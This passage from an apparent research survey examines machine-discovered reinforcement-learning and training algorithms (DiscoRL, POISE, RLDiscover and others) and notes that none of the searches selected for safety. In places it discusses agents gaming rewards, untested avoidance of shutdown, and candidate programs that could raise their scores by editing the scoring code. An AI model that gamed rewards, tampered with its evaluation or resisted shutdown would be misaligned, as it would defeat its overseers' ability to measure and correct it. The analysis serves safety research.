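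The discovery process repeats four steps:

1. Many agents play, each in its own environment. They all share one update rule, a network called the meta-network.
2. The meta-network processes a short stretch of each agent's experience, including rewards, the agent's own outputs and end-of-episode signals. It works backwards from the end of the stretch, so later events can influence the targets for earlier moments.
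3. It outputs targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ, and each agent's weights θ change to bring the agent's outputs closer to them.
4. After several updates, the outer loop estimates how much reward the agents now earn and adjusts the meta-network's weights η to increase it.

In the third step, each agent minimises

L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

where D is a distance similar to the KL divergence and L_aux covers the two outputs with a fixed purpose. Suppose an agent moves left or right with equal probability, and the target is 70 percent left. The update makes moving left more likely. No equation explains why the target is 70 percent. It is whatever the meta-network's weights produce from that stretch of experience.

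The fourth step uses a meta-gradient:

∇_η J ≈ E[ ∇_η θ · ∇_θ J(θ) ]

Here J is the expected reward. The factor ∇_θ J is how the reward would change with a small change in the agent's weights, and ∇_η θ is how those weights would have differed if the meta-network had been slightly different during the updates. Their product is a change to the meta-network that would have led to more reward. Computing it means differentiating through the agents' updates, which is so demanding that the calculation covers only a window of them. If a target causes bad behaviour long after the window closes, the meta-gradient does not capture that effect.

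People still designed much of the system. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), an independent summary of the article, lists the agent's architecture, the auxiliary outputs, the form of the loss and the outer-loop recipe as human-designed. The search discovered the function that turns experience into targets, and this function determines which behaviour an agent learns.

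### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar games

The first version, Disco57, learned from the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark and reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on them. This beat the human-designed rules in the comparison, including MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system that plans ahead. An interquartile mean is the average of the scores left after removing the lowest and highest quarters. On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, so the middle half of Disco57's scores averaged almost 14 times the human's lead over random play.

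Disco57 also worked in games that were not used to discover it. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and did respectably on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition, and it did not use the hand-made intermediate goals that can make the game easier to learn.

For Disco103, Oh and colleagues added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, to the training environments. The new rule performed about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Discovery took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores, compared with 64 hours on 1,024 cores for Disco57.

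The comparison suggests that training a rule in a wider range of environments makes its performance generalise better. Safe behaviour might generalise in the same way if the training environments rewarded it, but this experiment did not test that because its environments rewarded only high scores.

The headline number is also limited as a measure of safety because an interquartile mean across 57 games discards the equivalent of about 14 games' worth of the worst results. Trimming the extremes makes sense for comparing performance, since a few games with enormous scores would otherwise dominate the average. But a rule that trained agents disastrously in a tenth of its environments could have the same interquartile mean as one that never did.

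### What the learned predictions track

Oh and colleagues studied what the free predictions y and z came to represent. The predictions often spiked shortly before important events such as large rewards. They also carried information about the future entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions. They depended on different parts of the screen from those that most affected the policy and the value estimates.

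Changing an agent's later predictions strongly affected the meta-network's current targets. The rule had therefore learned a form of bootstrapping, in which predictions about later moments help train predictions about earlier ones. Human-designed rules also use bootstrapping, but people specify what the predictions in those rules mean.

These findings make DiscoRL easier to understand, but a developer can't use them to predict which behaviours it will strengthen in a new environment. A prediction that spikes before a large reward could spike whether the agent is about to earn that reward as intended or by exploiting a bug. The analysis also concerned Disco57, as Luo (2026) points out in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, whereas the weights that DeepMind released for anyone to use are those of Disco103.

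### Reward as the only criterion

The outer loop adjusted the meta-network to increase the reward that agents earned, and the published evaluations measured game scores. Oh and colleagues did not count broken constraints or damage to things that the reward ignores. They also did not test whether agents resist being switched off or collect points in ways the games' designers did not intend.

The outer loop can optimise for more than reward. In 2020, LPG's outer objective included terms that penalised overly large updates and overly certain predictions, because training was unstable without them. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) added a safety constraint to this kind of optimisation. It measures how far simulated robots exceed a permitted number of violations, but its meta-gradient tunes only one number in a human-designed algorithm, which sets how quickly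 the penalty for violations adapts. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) goes further and requires an agent to explore safely when it meets a new task, after practising in simulators where violations do no harm. It adapts a policy, so its guarantee does not cover a learned update rule such as DiscoRL.

Later work with Disco103 comes closer to measuring side effects and reward gaming. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a human-designed method for training teams. In one task, simulated robots all had to be at their assigned goals at the same time. After about a million steps, the Disco103 team earned slightly more reward than the MAPPO team (1.83 against 1.74) but completed the task in only 68 percent of episodes, compared with 95 percent for MAPPO. With unfamiliar partners,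 the completion rates were 46 percent for Disco103 and 95 percent for MAPPO.

Luo and Li attribute the low completion rate to compromises in which teammates keep distances small but don't all reach their goals. That would be a mild case of gaming, since the agents collect the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. However, imprecise steering near the goals could produce the same numbers. Either way, a search that ranked the two methods by reward would have selected the one that failed more often.

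Luo and Li also counted how often agents collided or blocked each other in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They trained agents in pairs and then tested them with ten unfamiliar partners. The pre-training values in this table are derived from the changes they report.

| Overcooked | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score with training partner | 2.8 | 18.5 |
| Score with unfamiliar partners, before training | 13.3 | 12.8 |
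| Score with unfamiliar partners, after training | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Time spent colliding or blocking, before training | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Time spent colliding or blocking, after training | 12.8% | 28.1% |

They credit Disco103 with a flexibility that keeps agents from settling into rigid habits. In the table, however, both methods made agents worse with unfamiliar partners than they had been before training, probably because some of those partners could cook well alone and an untrained agent seldom got in their way. Disco103's agents had learned little even with their own partners, so they may simply have had fewer habits to carry over to unfamiliar ones. Low skill cannot fully explain the result, because agents trained with OPEN, a learned optimiser, scored only 0.1 with their own partners and still lost 6.6 points with unfamiliar ones. A fair test of side effects would compare rules at equal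 levels of skill.

Nobody has tested whether Disco103's agents learn to avoid being shut down. The known theorems about interruption apply to particular human-designed rules and don't cover a trained meta-network. Luo's experiments show that how a rule handles end-of-episode signals can greatly affect performance. In Catch, a small ball-catching game, A2C scored 0.996 out of 1 with the signal and 0.001 without it. Hiding the signal from Disco103 in a simplified version of Breakout lowered the reward rate by only 0.004. The games differ, so these results can't be used to rank the two rules. The experiments also measured learning speed and skill, and an agent could do well on both while learning to disable its off switch.

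### Behaviour outside the training conditions

A learned rule can fail in a familiar game if the agent or training schedule is unfamiliar. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used Disco103 to train small agents for 4 million steps, whereas Oh and colleagues had trained agents on Atari for 200 million. In the four Atari games, the agents received the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input instead of the screen image. The comparison included the human-designed 2015 method DQN and a meta-network with random weights.

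| Task (mean score of five agents) | Random meta-network | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

DQN performed best on four of the six tasks. Disco103 had learned from all four Atari games during discovery, yet on Breakout it did hardly better than random weights. The test conditions were far from those it was built for, so these results do not establish how DiscoRL performs at full scale. They do show that claims about the rule's behaviour need to specify the agent's network, inputs and training length, as well as the game.

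GREMLIN is a rule that Gaspard discovered with DiscoRL's method, using 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. It improved on its random starting weights in all 26 test games but did worse than DQN in most of them. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents trained with it scored between 271 and 284, but the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the average for the random starting weights. A developer who trained only one agent and got one of the higher scores would have had no hint that the rule could also produce such low ones.

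Luo had similar trouble with Pong, another of the Atari games used to discover the rule. All 30 runs with Disco103 stayed near the lowest possible score. After a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network did not respond to any of 18 test images. Luo treats this as a fault in the setup that still needs to be diagnosed, which seems reasonable given the scores in the *Nature* article. It also means users who change the setup can break the rule without knowing which change was responsible.

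Disco103 is unusual in having a memory. Its recurrent state carries over from each update to the next, so the same experience can lead to different targets at different points in training. Luo tested what this memory does by multiplying all rewards in Catch by a constant. With its memory intact, Disco103 scored at least 0.8 for constants from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, it reached that score only for constants from 1 to 1,000. On a longer version of the game, the range covered only a factor of 1,000 even with the memory intact.

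Luo then gave new agents a memory from an earlier training run. With their rewards multiplied by 0.001, the new agents scored around 0.9 when the memory came from a run at the same scale. When it came from a run with rewards multiplied by 1,000, they scored 0.53 if the memory could adapt during training and 0.02 if Luo restored the old memory after each update. The rule's weights were identical in all these runs, so anyone who certifies such a rule would also have to specify its starting memory. A developer who resumes an interrupted run without restoring the memory would in effect be using a different algorithm.

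Another experiment shows how easily an effect of data handling can be mistaken for an effect of the update rule. Luo swapped the meanings of the actions halfway through training on Catch. Disco103 led DQN by 0.52 on a measure of performance after the switch, but DQN was learning from a much larger store of past experience, most of it now misleading. DQN led by 0.09 when the stores were the same size, and by 0.32 when Luo emptied DQN's store at the switch. Comparisons of safety could go wrong in the same way if a discovered rule comes with its own data handling.

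### Why a readable version is hard to get

One response to an unreadable rule is to find a formula that imitates it. Lu and colleagues did this by hand in 2022 for a small learned rule. Goldie and colleagues tried to automate the step and found that it works only for rules with few inputs. They did not attempt it for LPG, which has 19 inputs per step, because a formula covering 20 steps would need 380 variables, which they considered infeasible to search. In DiscoRL, a single free prediction of 600 numbers would add 12,000 variables over the same 20 steps.

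Their fitted formulas were not reliably safer to use in new environments either. Two of them, both imitating learned optimisers, produced undefined values outside the environments used for discovery. Such a problem is easier to notice in a readable formula, but only if someone checks for it.

Rules that a language model wrote as code gave mixed results. For one component of reinforcement learning, the language model's proposals did worst in the environments used for discovery and best in new ones. Goldie and colleagues attribute this to the proposals' similarity to PPO, the widely used human-designed algorithm that the search started from. When a rule had many unusual inputs, the language model failed to make good use of them, and only neural-network rules worked well. The team ran each search only once, so the exact ranking may not hold up. The pattern is still a safety concern, because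 the method that scales best produces the rules that are hardest to read.

Copying a learned rule into a second neural network sometimes improved the rule's performance in new environments. LPG has about 200,000 weights, and a copy with layers half as wide did better than the original on small Atari-like games. The copy is no easier to read, and it could keep any undesirable tendencies the original had.

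Reading the agent's predictions may not be a reliable substitute. Luo and Li report that one of Disco103's predictions became almost uniform when several agents learned together, which would mean it carried hardly any information about what was coming. However, the entropy they report for this prediction over 600 categories is 8.485, which exceeds the maximum possible value of ln 600, or about 6.40. Until someone explains this discrepancy, it is unclear how much of the meaning that Oh and colleagues found in Disco57's predictions remains when several agents learn together.

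### The distance to language models

Apparently no one has publicly reported training a language model with Disco103 or a similar neural update rule. The published experiments use games, simulated robots and small test environments. One likely obstacle is the number of possible actions. An Atari agent chooses among at most 18 actions, while a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens. At 600 numbers per action, the prediction z alone would require 60 million numbers for every token the model writes, unless someone redesigned that part.

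Even if the engineering worked, Disco103 might not preserve safe behaviour that a language model had already learned. Language models start reinforcement learning after extensive earlier training, which may include learning to refuse dangerous requests, and GRPO's KL term helps to preserve such behaviour. DiscoRL's agents start with random weights, so the search that produced Disco103 did not test whether the rule preserves good behaviour an agent already has.

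## Code search over whole training procedures

Searches over code can start from a program that already trains language models, such as an implementation of GRPO, and people can read the programs they produce. DiscoRL's meta-network lacks both advantages. The candidates are also larger than those in the DiscoPOP search, which varied only the loss.

### The search loop

Most of these systems borrow their structure from biological evolution. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe an open-source version from Sakana AI that works roughly like this:

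1. An archive holds programs together with their scores. At the start it contains one program, usually written by a person.
2. The search picks a parent from the archive, usually favouring high scores. One option makes the chance of picking a program proportional to r^(−α), where r is its rank. With ten programs and α = 1, the best has a 34 percent chance and the worst 3 percent.
3. A language model receives the parent's code and score, along with a few other programs for inspiration. It edits some lines, rewrites the whole program or combines two programs.
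4. The search runs the new program and scores the result. If the program is a training algorithm, this step means training a model.
5. The new program and its score go into the archive. Because the archive has a fixed size, weak programs eventually drop out.

Running a program is the most resource-intensive step, so ShinkaEvolve first compares new code with existing programs. If the new code is very similar to one of them, another language model checks whether the difference is meaningful. The system also marks parts of the code as off limits and rejects any edit to them. Without this restriction, a candidate program could raise its score by changing the scoring code.

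### POISE and its 63 variants of GRPO

POISE, a system that Xia and colleagues built at Fudan University, applies this loop to reinforcement learning for language models. Gemini 3 Pro proposes each algorithm, writes the code and diagnoses the training run. POISE archives the diagnosis for use in later proposals. It chooses parent algorithms partly by estimating how good their descendants might become. This helped, since the best algorithm descended from one that had scored well below GRPO.

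Every candidate trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on the same 5,000 problems for eight passes. The selection score was a weighted average of six mathematics tests. On three of them, the model had 32 attempts at each problem, which counted as correct if any attempt was right, and on the other three it had one attempt.

The main run evaluated GRPO and 63 variants, about two dozen of which beat GRPO. The table shows GRPO and the best and worst variants.

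| Test | Weight | GRPO | VM-AV-GRPO (best) | GCE-GRPO (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, 32 attempts | 0.20 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME25, 32 attempts | 0.20 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 0.0 |
| AMC, 32 attempts | 0.15 | 84.3 | 88.0 | 1.2 |
| MATH-500, one attempt | 0.15 | 72.4 | 73.6 | 53.0 |
| Minerva, one attempt | 0.15 | 24.6 | 24.3 | 15.1 |
| OlympiadBench, one attempt | 0.15 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 24.4 |
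| Weighted score | | 47.8 | 52.5 | 14.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from AIME25, which has only 30 problems. A rise from 26.7 to 43.3 percent means the model solved 13 problems instead of 8. Those five problems account for 3.3 points of the weighted score's 4.6-point rise.

Five problems is not much, because a model that solves a problem in only 2 percent of its attempts has a 48 percent chance of getting credit for it. A repeat of the test could easily give a different count. Another candidate, DSV-GRPO, solved four more AIME25 problems than GRPO but four fewer AIME24 problems, even though the tests are of the same kind. Xia and colleagues report one score per algorithm, without error bars.

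Xia and colleagues call the six tests held-out. The tests were kept out of the training data, but the search used them to rank its candidates, so 52.5 is a selection score and some of it is probably luck. Testing on different problems, or running the training a few more times with each algorithm, would show how much. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether the mechanisms transfer to dialogue, programming or tool use.

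People also find small improvements to GRPO by hand. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed only the clipping. Their version raised the average on five English mathematics tests from 37.3 to 38.3 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and by 0.9 and 0.1 points for two smaller ones. They conclude that clipping is unnecessary for learning mathematics. They did not measure whether clipping protects anything else the model has learned, such as refusals.

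### Analytic-variance scaling and validity masking

Xia and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to two mechanisms. The first, analytic-variance scaling, concerns the number by which GRPO divides when it turns rewards into advantages. If one answer in eight is right, it should get a larger push than each of four right answers in eight, because success on that problem is rarer. The search introduced the mechanism in a variant called AV-GRPO, which scored 50.9. It divides by

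σ = √(mean of the squared rewards − square of the mean reward)

This is the textbook shortcut for computing an ordinary standard deviation, so it gives the same number GRPO already uses. Both methods give a right answer an advantage of 2.65 when it is the only one in eight, and 1 when four of the eight are right.

AV-GRPO's formula does differ from that of its parent, BN-GRPO, which divided by a single number for the whole batch. Under BN-GRPO's rule, the lone right answer got 1.75 times the push of each of the four, compared with 2.65 times under AV-GRPO. AV-GRPO therefore restored a feature of GRPO that its parent had removed. It also sets a minimum for σ, punishes badly formatted answers more strictly and gives less encouragement to varied output. Its lead over GRPO must come from these other changes or from chance. Xia and colleagues caution that the gain reflects several changes together.

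The discovered algorithm's code is readable and comes with a plain-English explanation, but the explanation emphasises a formula that is equivalent to the old one. A reviewer who relied on this explanation would look for side effects in the wrong place.

Validity masking is a substantive change. An answer is valid if it follows the required format, even if it is wrong. Suppose four of eight answers are invalid and earn −1, while the other four are valid but wrong and earn 0. The mean is −0.5, so the valid but wrong answers are above average and get an advantage of +1, and training makes them more likely.

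VM-AV-GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation from the valid answers alone and gives every invalid answer a fixed penalty. It also adds a small amount of imaginary data to the mean, so that the mean is not exactly zero when a group has no correct answers. If this data is one imaginary success and one failure, each wrong answer in the example gets an advantage of about −0.45, so training now discourages it.

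VM-AV-GRPO also divides the penalty for a valid but wrong answer by the answer's length relative to the average, within limits. A wrong answer of twice the average length gets half the penalty, and one of half the average length gets double. This could teach a model to be long-winded when it does not know the answer. The selection score for the main run did not account for length, so it did not steer the search away from this habit.

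### Failed candidates

GCE-GRPO scored 33.8 points below GRPO. The model still solved 53 percent of MATH-500, where it always chose the most likely next token. On AIME and AMC, it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, and it solved no AIME problems and only one AMC problem in 32 attempts each. Training had probably flattened those probabilities so much that sampling produced nonsense, even though the most likely continuation was often still sensible. A safety test that used only the most likely answers could miss a change like this.

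Some changes meant to make training more stable failed. SA-GRPO, which was meant to avoid extreme advantages, scored 34.5. The search also changed the KL term, although it was scored only on mathematics. In RF-GRPO, the pull towards the reference model depended on performance and grew when every answer in a group had failed. RF-GRPO scored 48.1, slightly above GRPO.

In a separate experiment, Xia and colleagues told POISE to prefer algorithms that shorten the model's answers without losing accuracy. The best of the ten variants cut the average length by 29 percent and raised the weighted score to 51.7. Four variants made answers longer, one by a factor of 2.3. A written instruction can steer the search, but researchers still need to measure each result. The same would apply to an instruction to preserve refusals.

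Xia and colleagues warn that automated search could produce "unstable or misaligned optimization strategies" and list standardised evaluation and human oversight among their safeguards. Their own evaluation consisted of the six mathematics tests.

### Update rules without the usual parts

POISE stays close to GRPO. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to push the search away from familiar designs by prohibiting three standard mechanisms: separate networks for acting and evaluating, bootstrapping from value estimates, and temporal-difference errors, which measure how far successive value estimates disagree. They kept the agent's network and the optimiser fixed, and the language model wrote the rest of the update rule.

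The search evaluated each candidate by using it to train agents on five control tasks with five random seeds per task. These 25 training runs are far more than most searches run for one candidate, and each generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs. Two searches used GPT-5.2 and two used Claude Opus 4.5, each for ten generations. GPT-5.2's best rules scored 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude's scored 0.37 to 0.47, so only GPT-5.2's were tested further.

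Under both winning rules, the agent learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. In CG-FPD, the agent learns to imitate the plans, while in DF-CWP-CP it learns by adjusting its behaviour inside the simulated future. The table compares both rules with human-designed algorithms on the five tasks not used in the search, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Best human-designed result | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
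|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −2.05 (SAC) | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Swimmer | 95.0 (PPO) | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 (several) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,595 (SAC) | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | −25.5 (PPO and SAC) | −27.2 | −39.9 |

The rules also work on tasks not used in the search, with one clear win and one clear loss. The comparison favors the rules more than it appears to, because Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the rules' settings after the search, apparently on the evaluation tasks as well. They also judge that the rules recombine known mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new form of update.

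The selection score was the highest reward that an agent reached at any point in training. An agent that peaks early and then deteriorates therefore scores as well as one that stays at the same peak, and the learning curves show that both rules often failed to sustain their best performance. When Sygkounas and colleagues added a conventional value estimate to CG-FPD, results varied less between seeds but the peaks were lower. On LunarLander, the average peak fell from 241 to 195. A search that ranks rules by peak reward would rank the modified version lower, though a developer who wants predictable behaviour might prefer it. Anyone testing such a rule for safety also has to specify which checkpoint they used, because a result for the best checkpoint may not hold for the last.

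### AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's general system for evolving code, to improve two families of algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. These algorithms compute strategies directly and do not train a neural network, but the study includes an unusually good test of what a search has learned.

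One of the families, counterfactual regret minimisation, plays a game against itself many times. For each decision, it tracks how much better every alternative would have done and shifts towards those that would have done better. It outputs an average of the strategies it used along the way. AlphaEvolve ranked candidates on four games by exploitability, which is how much players could gain by switching to the best possible reply. Li, Schultz and colleagues then tested the winner, VAD-CFR, on fourteen more games. It had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18.

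They then tested VAD-CFR with parts removed. One component tracks how volatile the regrets are. Removing it made exploitability about seven times as high on the four selection games but only about 7 percent higher on the others. A version that kept just three core ideas was about six times as exploitable on the selection games but about a quarter less exploitable on the others. Much of the complexity had only fit the algorithm to the four games used in the search.

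One of the core ideas may also be fitted to the search. VAD-CFR ignores the first 500 rounds when it computes the average strategy, and the evaluation lasted exactly 1,000 rounds. A run of another length would presumably need a different cutoff.

Stripping down a discovered algorithm in this way makes it easier to understand and may make it more reliable. It also produces a different algorithm, so developers would have to repeat any safety tests they had run on the original.

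Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to discover new load-balancing losses for mixture-of-experts language models. These models send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, and a load-balancing loss keeps them from overusing some of them. Someone reviewing a training recipe for safety might not think to check a term like this, because it is separate from the main objective.

### Searches from autumn 2026

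Recent work tries to reduce the compute needed to test candidates. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) evolves five components of standard algorithms for control tasks. It gives about 230 candidates a short training run with one seed, promotes about 18 to a longer run with two seeds, and trains the best five in full with three seeds. Each search takes about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for training every candidate in full.

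The winners had a higher average reward than the starting algorithm on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The results for individual seeds were less uniform, as in these three robot-arm tasks.

| Task | Starting algorithm, three seeds | Discovered algorithm, three seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 7, 10, 4 | 3, 2,887, 4 | 141 times as high |
| Insert a peg | 26, 5, 3,425 | 4,607, 3, 4,617 | +167% |
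| Open a door | 3,621, 3,445, 1,652 | 381, 4,482, 4,437 | +6.7% |

The pick-and-place result comes from a single successful run. On the door task, the worst run's score fell from 1,652 to 381 but the average rose, so a search that ranks by averages would rank the change as an improvement.

Li, Ge and colleagues checked for several of these problems. They retested nine winners and found that seven scored lower than they had during the search. When they started from stronger public implementations, the median gain shrank from 39.8 to 2.6 percent, and most gains were smaller than the variation between seeds. They also tried each of four winners on eight other tasks. Three improved on the starting algorithm on six or seven of the tasks, but the fourth improved on only two, probably because it contained fixed step counts that suited its original task.

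The most common discovery, found in 24 of the 26 winners, was a robust loss for the critic, the network that estimates future reward. A robust loss makes training steadier by giving large errors less influence than squared error does. But it could also make an agent underestimate rare disasters. Suppose an action earns 1 in 99 percent of cases and −1,000 in the rest. Its average reward is −9.01, and a critic trained with squared error converges to that value. With the Huber loss, a common robust loss, and a threshold of 1, the critic converges to 0.99, so the action looks good.

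The RLDiscover tasks were not designed to test for this, and the effect would vary between winners. Many winners adapt the threshold during training, and some penalise overestimates more heavily, which counteracts the effect. Robust losses are also not new, since the human-designed DQN uses one. But a search that ranks by average reward on ordinary tasks will tend to favour such a loss even if it is unsuitable where rare disasters matter.

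RLDiscover can also change the reward the agent learns from. The winning algorithm for one walking task multiplies the reward by ten and adds a movement bonus that fades over time. If the original reward had included a penalty for unsafe movement, the bonus would have worked against that penalty.

Other systems save compute by monitoring training more closely or doing less of it. In *LLMZero* (2026), language-model agents choose settings for reinforcement learning, inspect plots during each run and stop runs early if they look unpromising. The search scores each attempt by the best validation score it reached at any time, so it rewards peak performance, as Sygkounas and colleagues' search does. The system in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (October 2026) learns mostly from predicted gains and uses a small number of real training runs to calibrate the predictions. This search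 takes much less compute, but most proposals never produce a trained model that anyone could test for safety.

### What the searches measured

The table covers the main discovery studies so far. "Outside tests" are evaluations that the search did not use to rank candidates.

| Study | Form of the algorithm | Selection score | Outside tests | Safety measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (DiscoPOP) | Loss formula | GPT-4's marks on MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, summaries, film reviews | No |
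| Alfano and colleagues | Small neural networks that define a loss | Reward of simulated robots | Chat quality of language models | No |
| Gu and colleagues (AutoPref) | Programs for loss and weighting | Quality of routes and schedules | Other problem sizes | No |
| Oh and colleagues (DiscoRL) | Neural update rule | Reward in games | Unfamiliar games | No |
| Xia and colleagues (POISE) | Training procedure in code | Six mathematics tests | None | No |
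| Sygkounas and colleagues | Update rule in code | Peak reward on five control tasks | Five other tasks, after tuning | No |
| Li, Schultz and colleagues (AlphaEvolve) | Game-solving rule in code | Exploitability on four games | Fourteen other games | No |
| Li, Ge and colleagues (RLDiscover) | Five components in code | Average reward on one task | Other tasks, for four winners | Not in selection; the researchers read the winning code for reward hacking |

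None of these searches used a safety measure to choose an algorithm. The closest thing to a safety measurement after a search is the RLDiscover audit, which looked for cheating on the score but did not test how agents behave when safety is at stake.

The missing measurements are not evidence that the algorithms are unsafe. Most of the trained agents control simulated robots or play games, so they have no harmful requests to refuse. Even POISE's small mathematics model probably refused so few requests before training that training could not have reduced its refusals much. Work on human-designed algorithms often lacks the same measurements, as with Carrino and colleagues' simplified GRPO.

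This gap means that a high score is no reason to expect safe behaviour. If an algorithm's effect on refusals is unrelated to its effect on mathematics, picking the best of 64 by mathematics score is the same as picking at random for refusals. If the two effects conflict, the search will tend to pick an algorithm that is worse than average for refusals, and if they go together, it will tend to pick a better one. The published scores don't show which of these is true.

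Measuring the safety of models trained by each candidate algorithm would not be especially difficult. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves small sets of additional weights for a language model with 7 billion parameters. It selects partly for harmlessness, although it doesn't search for a training algorithm. In every generation, each candidate answers the same 256 prompts, and an existing classifier labels the answers as safe or unsafe. POISE already generates 32 answers to every AIME and AMC problem for each algorithm it tests, so generating a few hundred more to test safety would add little computation.

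## What is publicly known about their use in deployed models

DiscoPOP, DiscoRL and POISE came out of research projects. It is hard to tell from company announcements whether anyone has used similar algorithms to train a product, because companies use phrases like "AI improving AI" for several kinds of work.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot with DPO. An AI agent might write the script that loads the data, starts the run and restarts it after a crash. It might also make the same calculation run faster on the company's chips, or replace DPO's loss with a different formula. Only the new formula raises the question of carry-over, because the script and the speed-up don't change DPO's loss.

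These kinds of work can overlap. Code meant to implement one loss can implement another by mistake, as GPT-4's faulty label smoothing did in the DiscoPOP search. A speed-up that relies on less precise arithmetic can also affect what a model learns.

### Faster computation

*AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, May 2025) reported that the code-evolving system it describes had sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models the system runs on. The system found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made the operation 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Splitting the multiplication differently does not change its result, apart from rounding, so Gemini's objective and update rule stayed the same.

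Engineers can check a speed-up like this by comparing the new code's output with the old code's, but that test doesn't work for a new loss function, which is meant to produce a different model.

AlphaEvolve can also change how a system learns. It rewrote parts of an optimisation procedure, including the optimiser and the loss function, to find new algorithms for matrix multiplication. The announcement reports no such change to Gemini's training.

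Newer models are making people faster at this kind of engineering. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

### A discovered optimiser in Google's advertising

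The clearest public case of a machine-found update rule in a product is an optimiser called Lion. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found it by searching over short programs. If g is the current gradient and m is a running average of past gradients, Lion changes the weights by

−η · sign(a·m + (1 − a)·g)

where η is the step size and a is a setting between 0 and 1. (The full rule also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.) The sign function keeps only the direction of the change, so every weight moves by the same amount. The standard optimiser, Adam, scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Adam therefore has to store a second running average, and Lion needs less memory.

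Chen and colleagues reported in February 2023 that Google was using Lion in production to train its model for predicting clicks on search ads. Lion changes the update rule but not the objective, and two optimisers can reach different weights from the same objective. Because the ads model only predicts clicks, this deployment provides no evidence about whether training with Lion preserves a model's refusals.

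Chen and colleagues found that Lion also trains language models about as well as Adam or better. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) cautions that optimisers found on small models need especially careful validation before people rely on them in full-scale training.

### AI agents in post-training

Post-training is the stage in which developers teach a language model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, which is now available to the public. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short prompt telling it to find the right training configuration, choose the GPUs, launch the script and check that the run was working.

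Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model, which Liu estimated would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Sol was therefore mainly running training code that people had developed. But settings such as the KL coefficient are also part of a training algorithm. The Decoder's article does not list the settings Sol changed, and OpenAI redacted part of the prompt.

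The Chinese company MiniMax made a broader claim in March 2026, saying that its model M2.7 had taken on 30 to 50 percent of the workload in some research and development scenarios, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). MiniMax says the model built tools for reinforcement-learning experiments and then improved its "learning process and harness". A harness is the software around a model, and changing it does not change the model's weights. "Learning process" might refer to the training algorithm or to the notes that the model kept between experiments.

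Anthropic has had one Claude model prepare training data for another, but only in an experiment. None of these companies describes a released chatbot trained with a loss function or reinforcement-learning rule that an AI invented. Some developers may have used the DiscoPOP option in Hugging Face's library, but its availability isn't evidence that anyone did.

### InnovationEval

Companies could be using such algorithms without announcing it, but tests published in the second half of 2026 suggest that AI agents were not yet good at inventing them.

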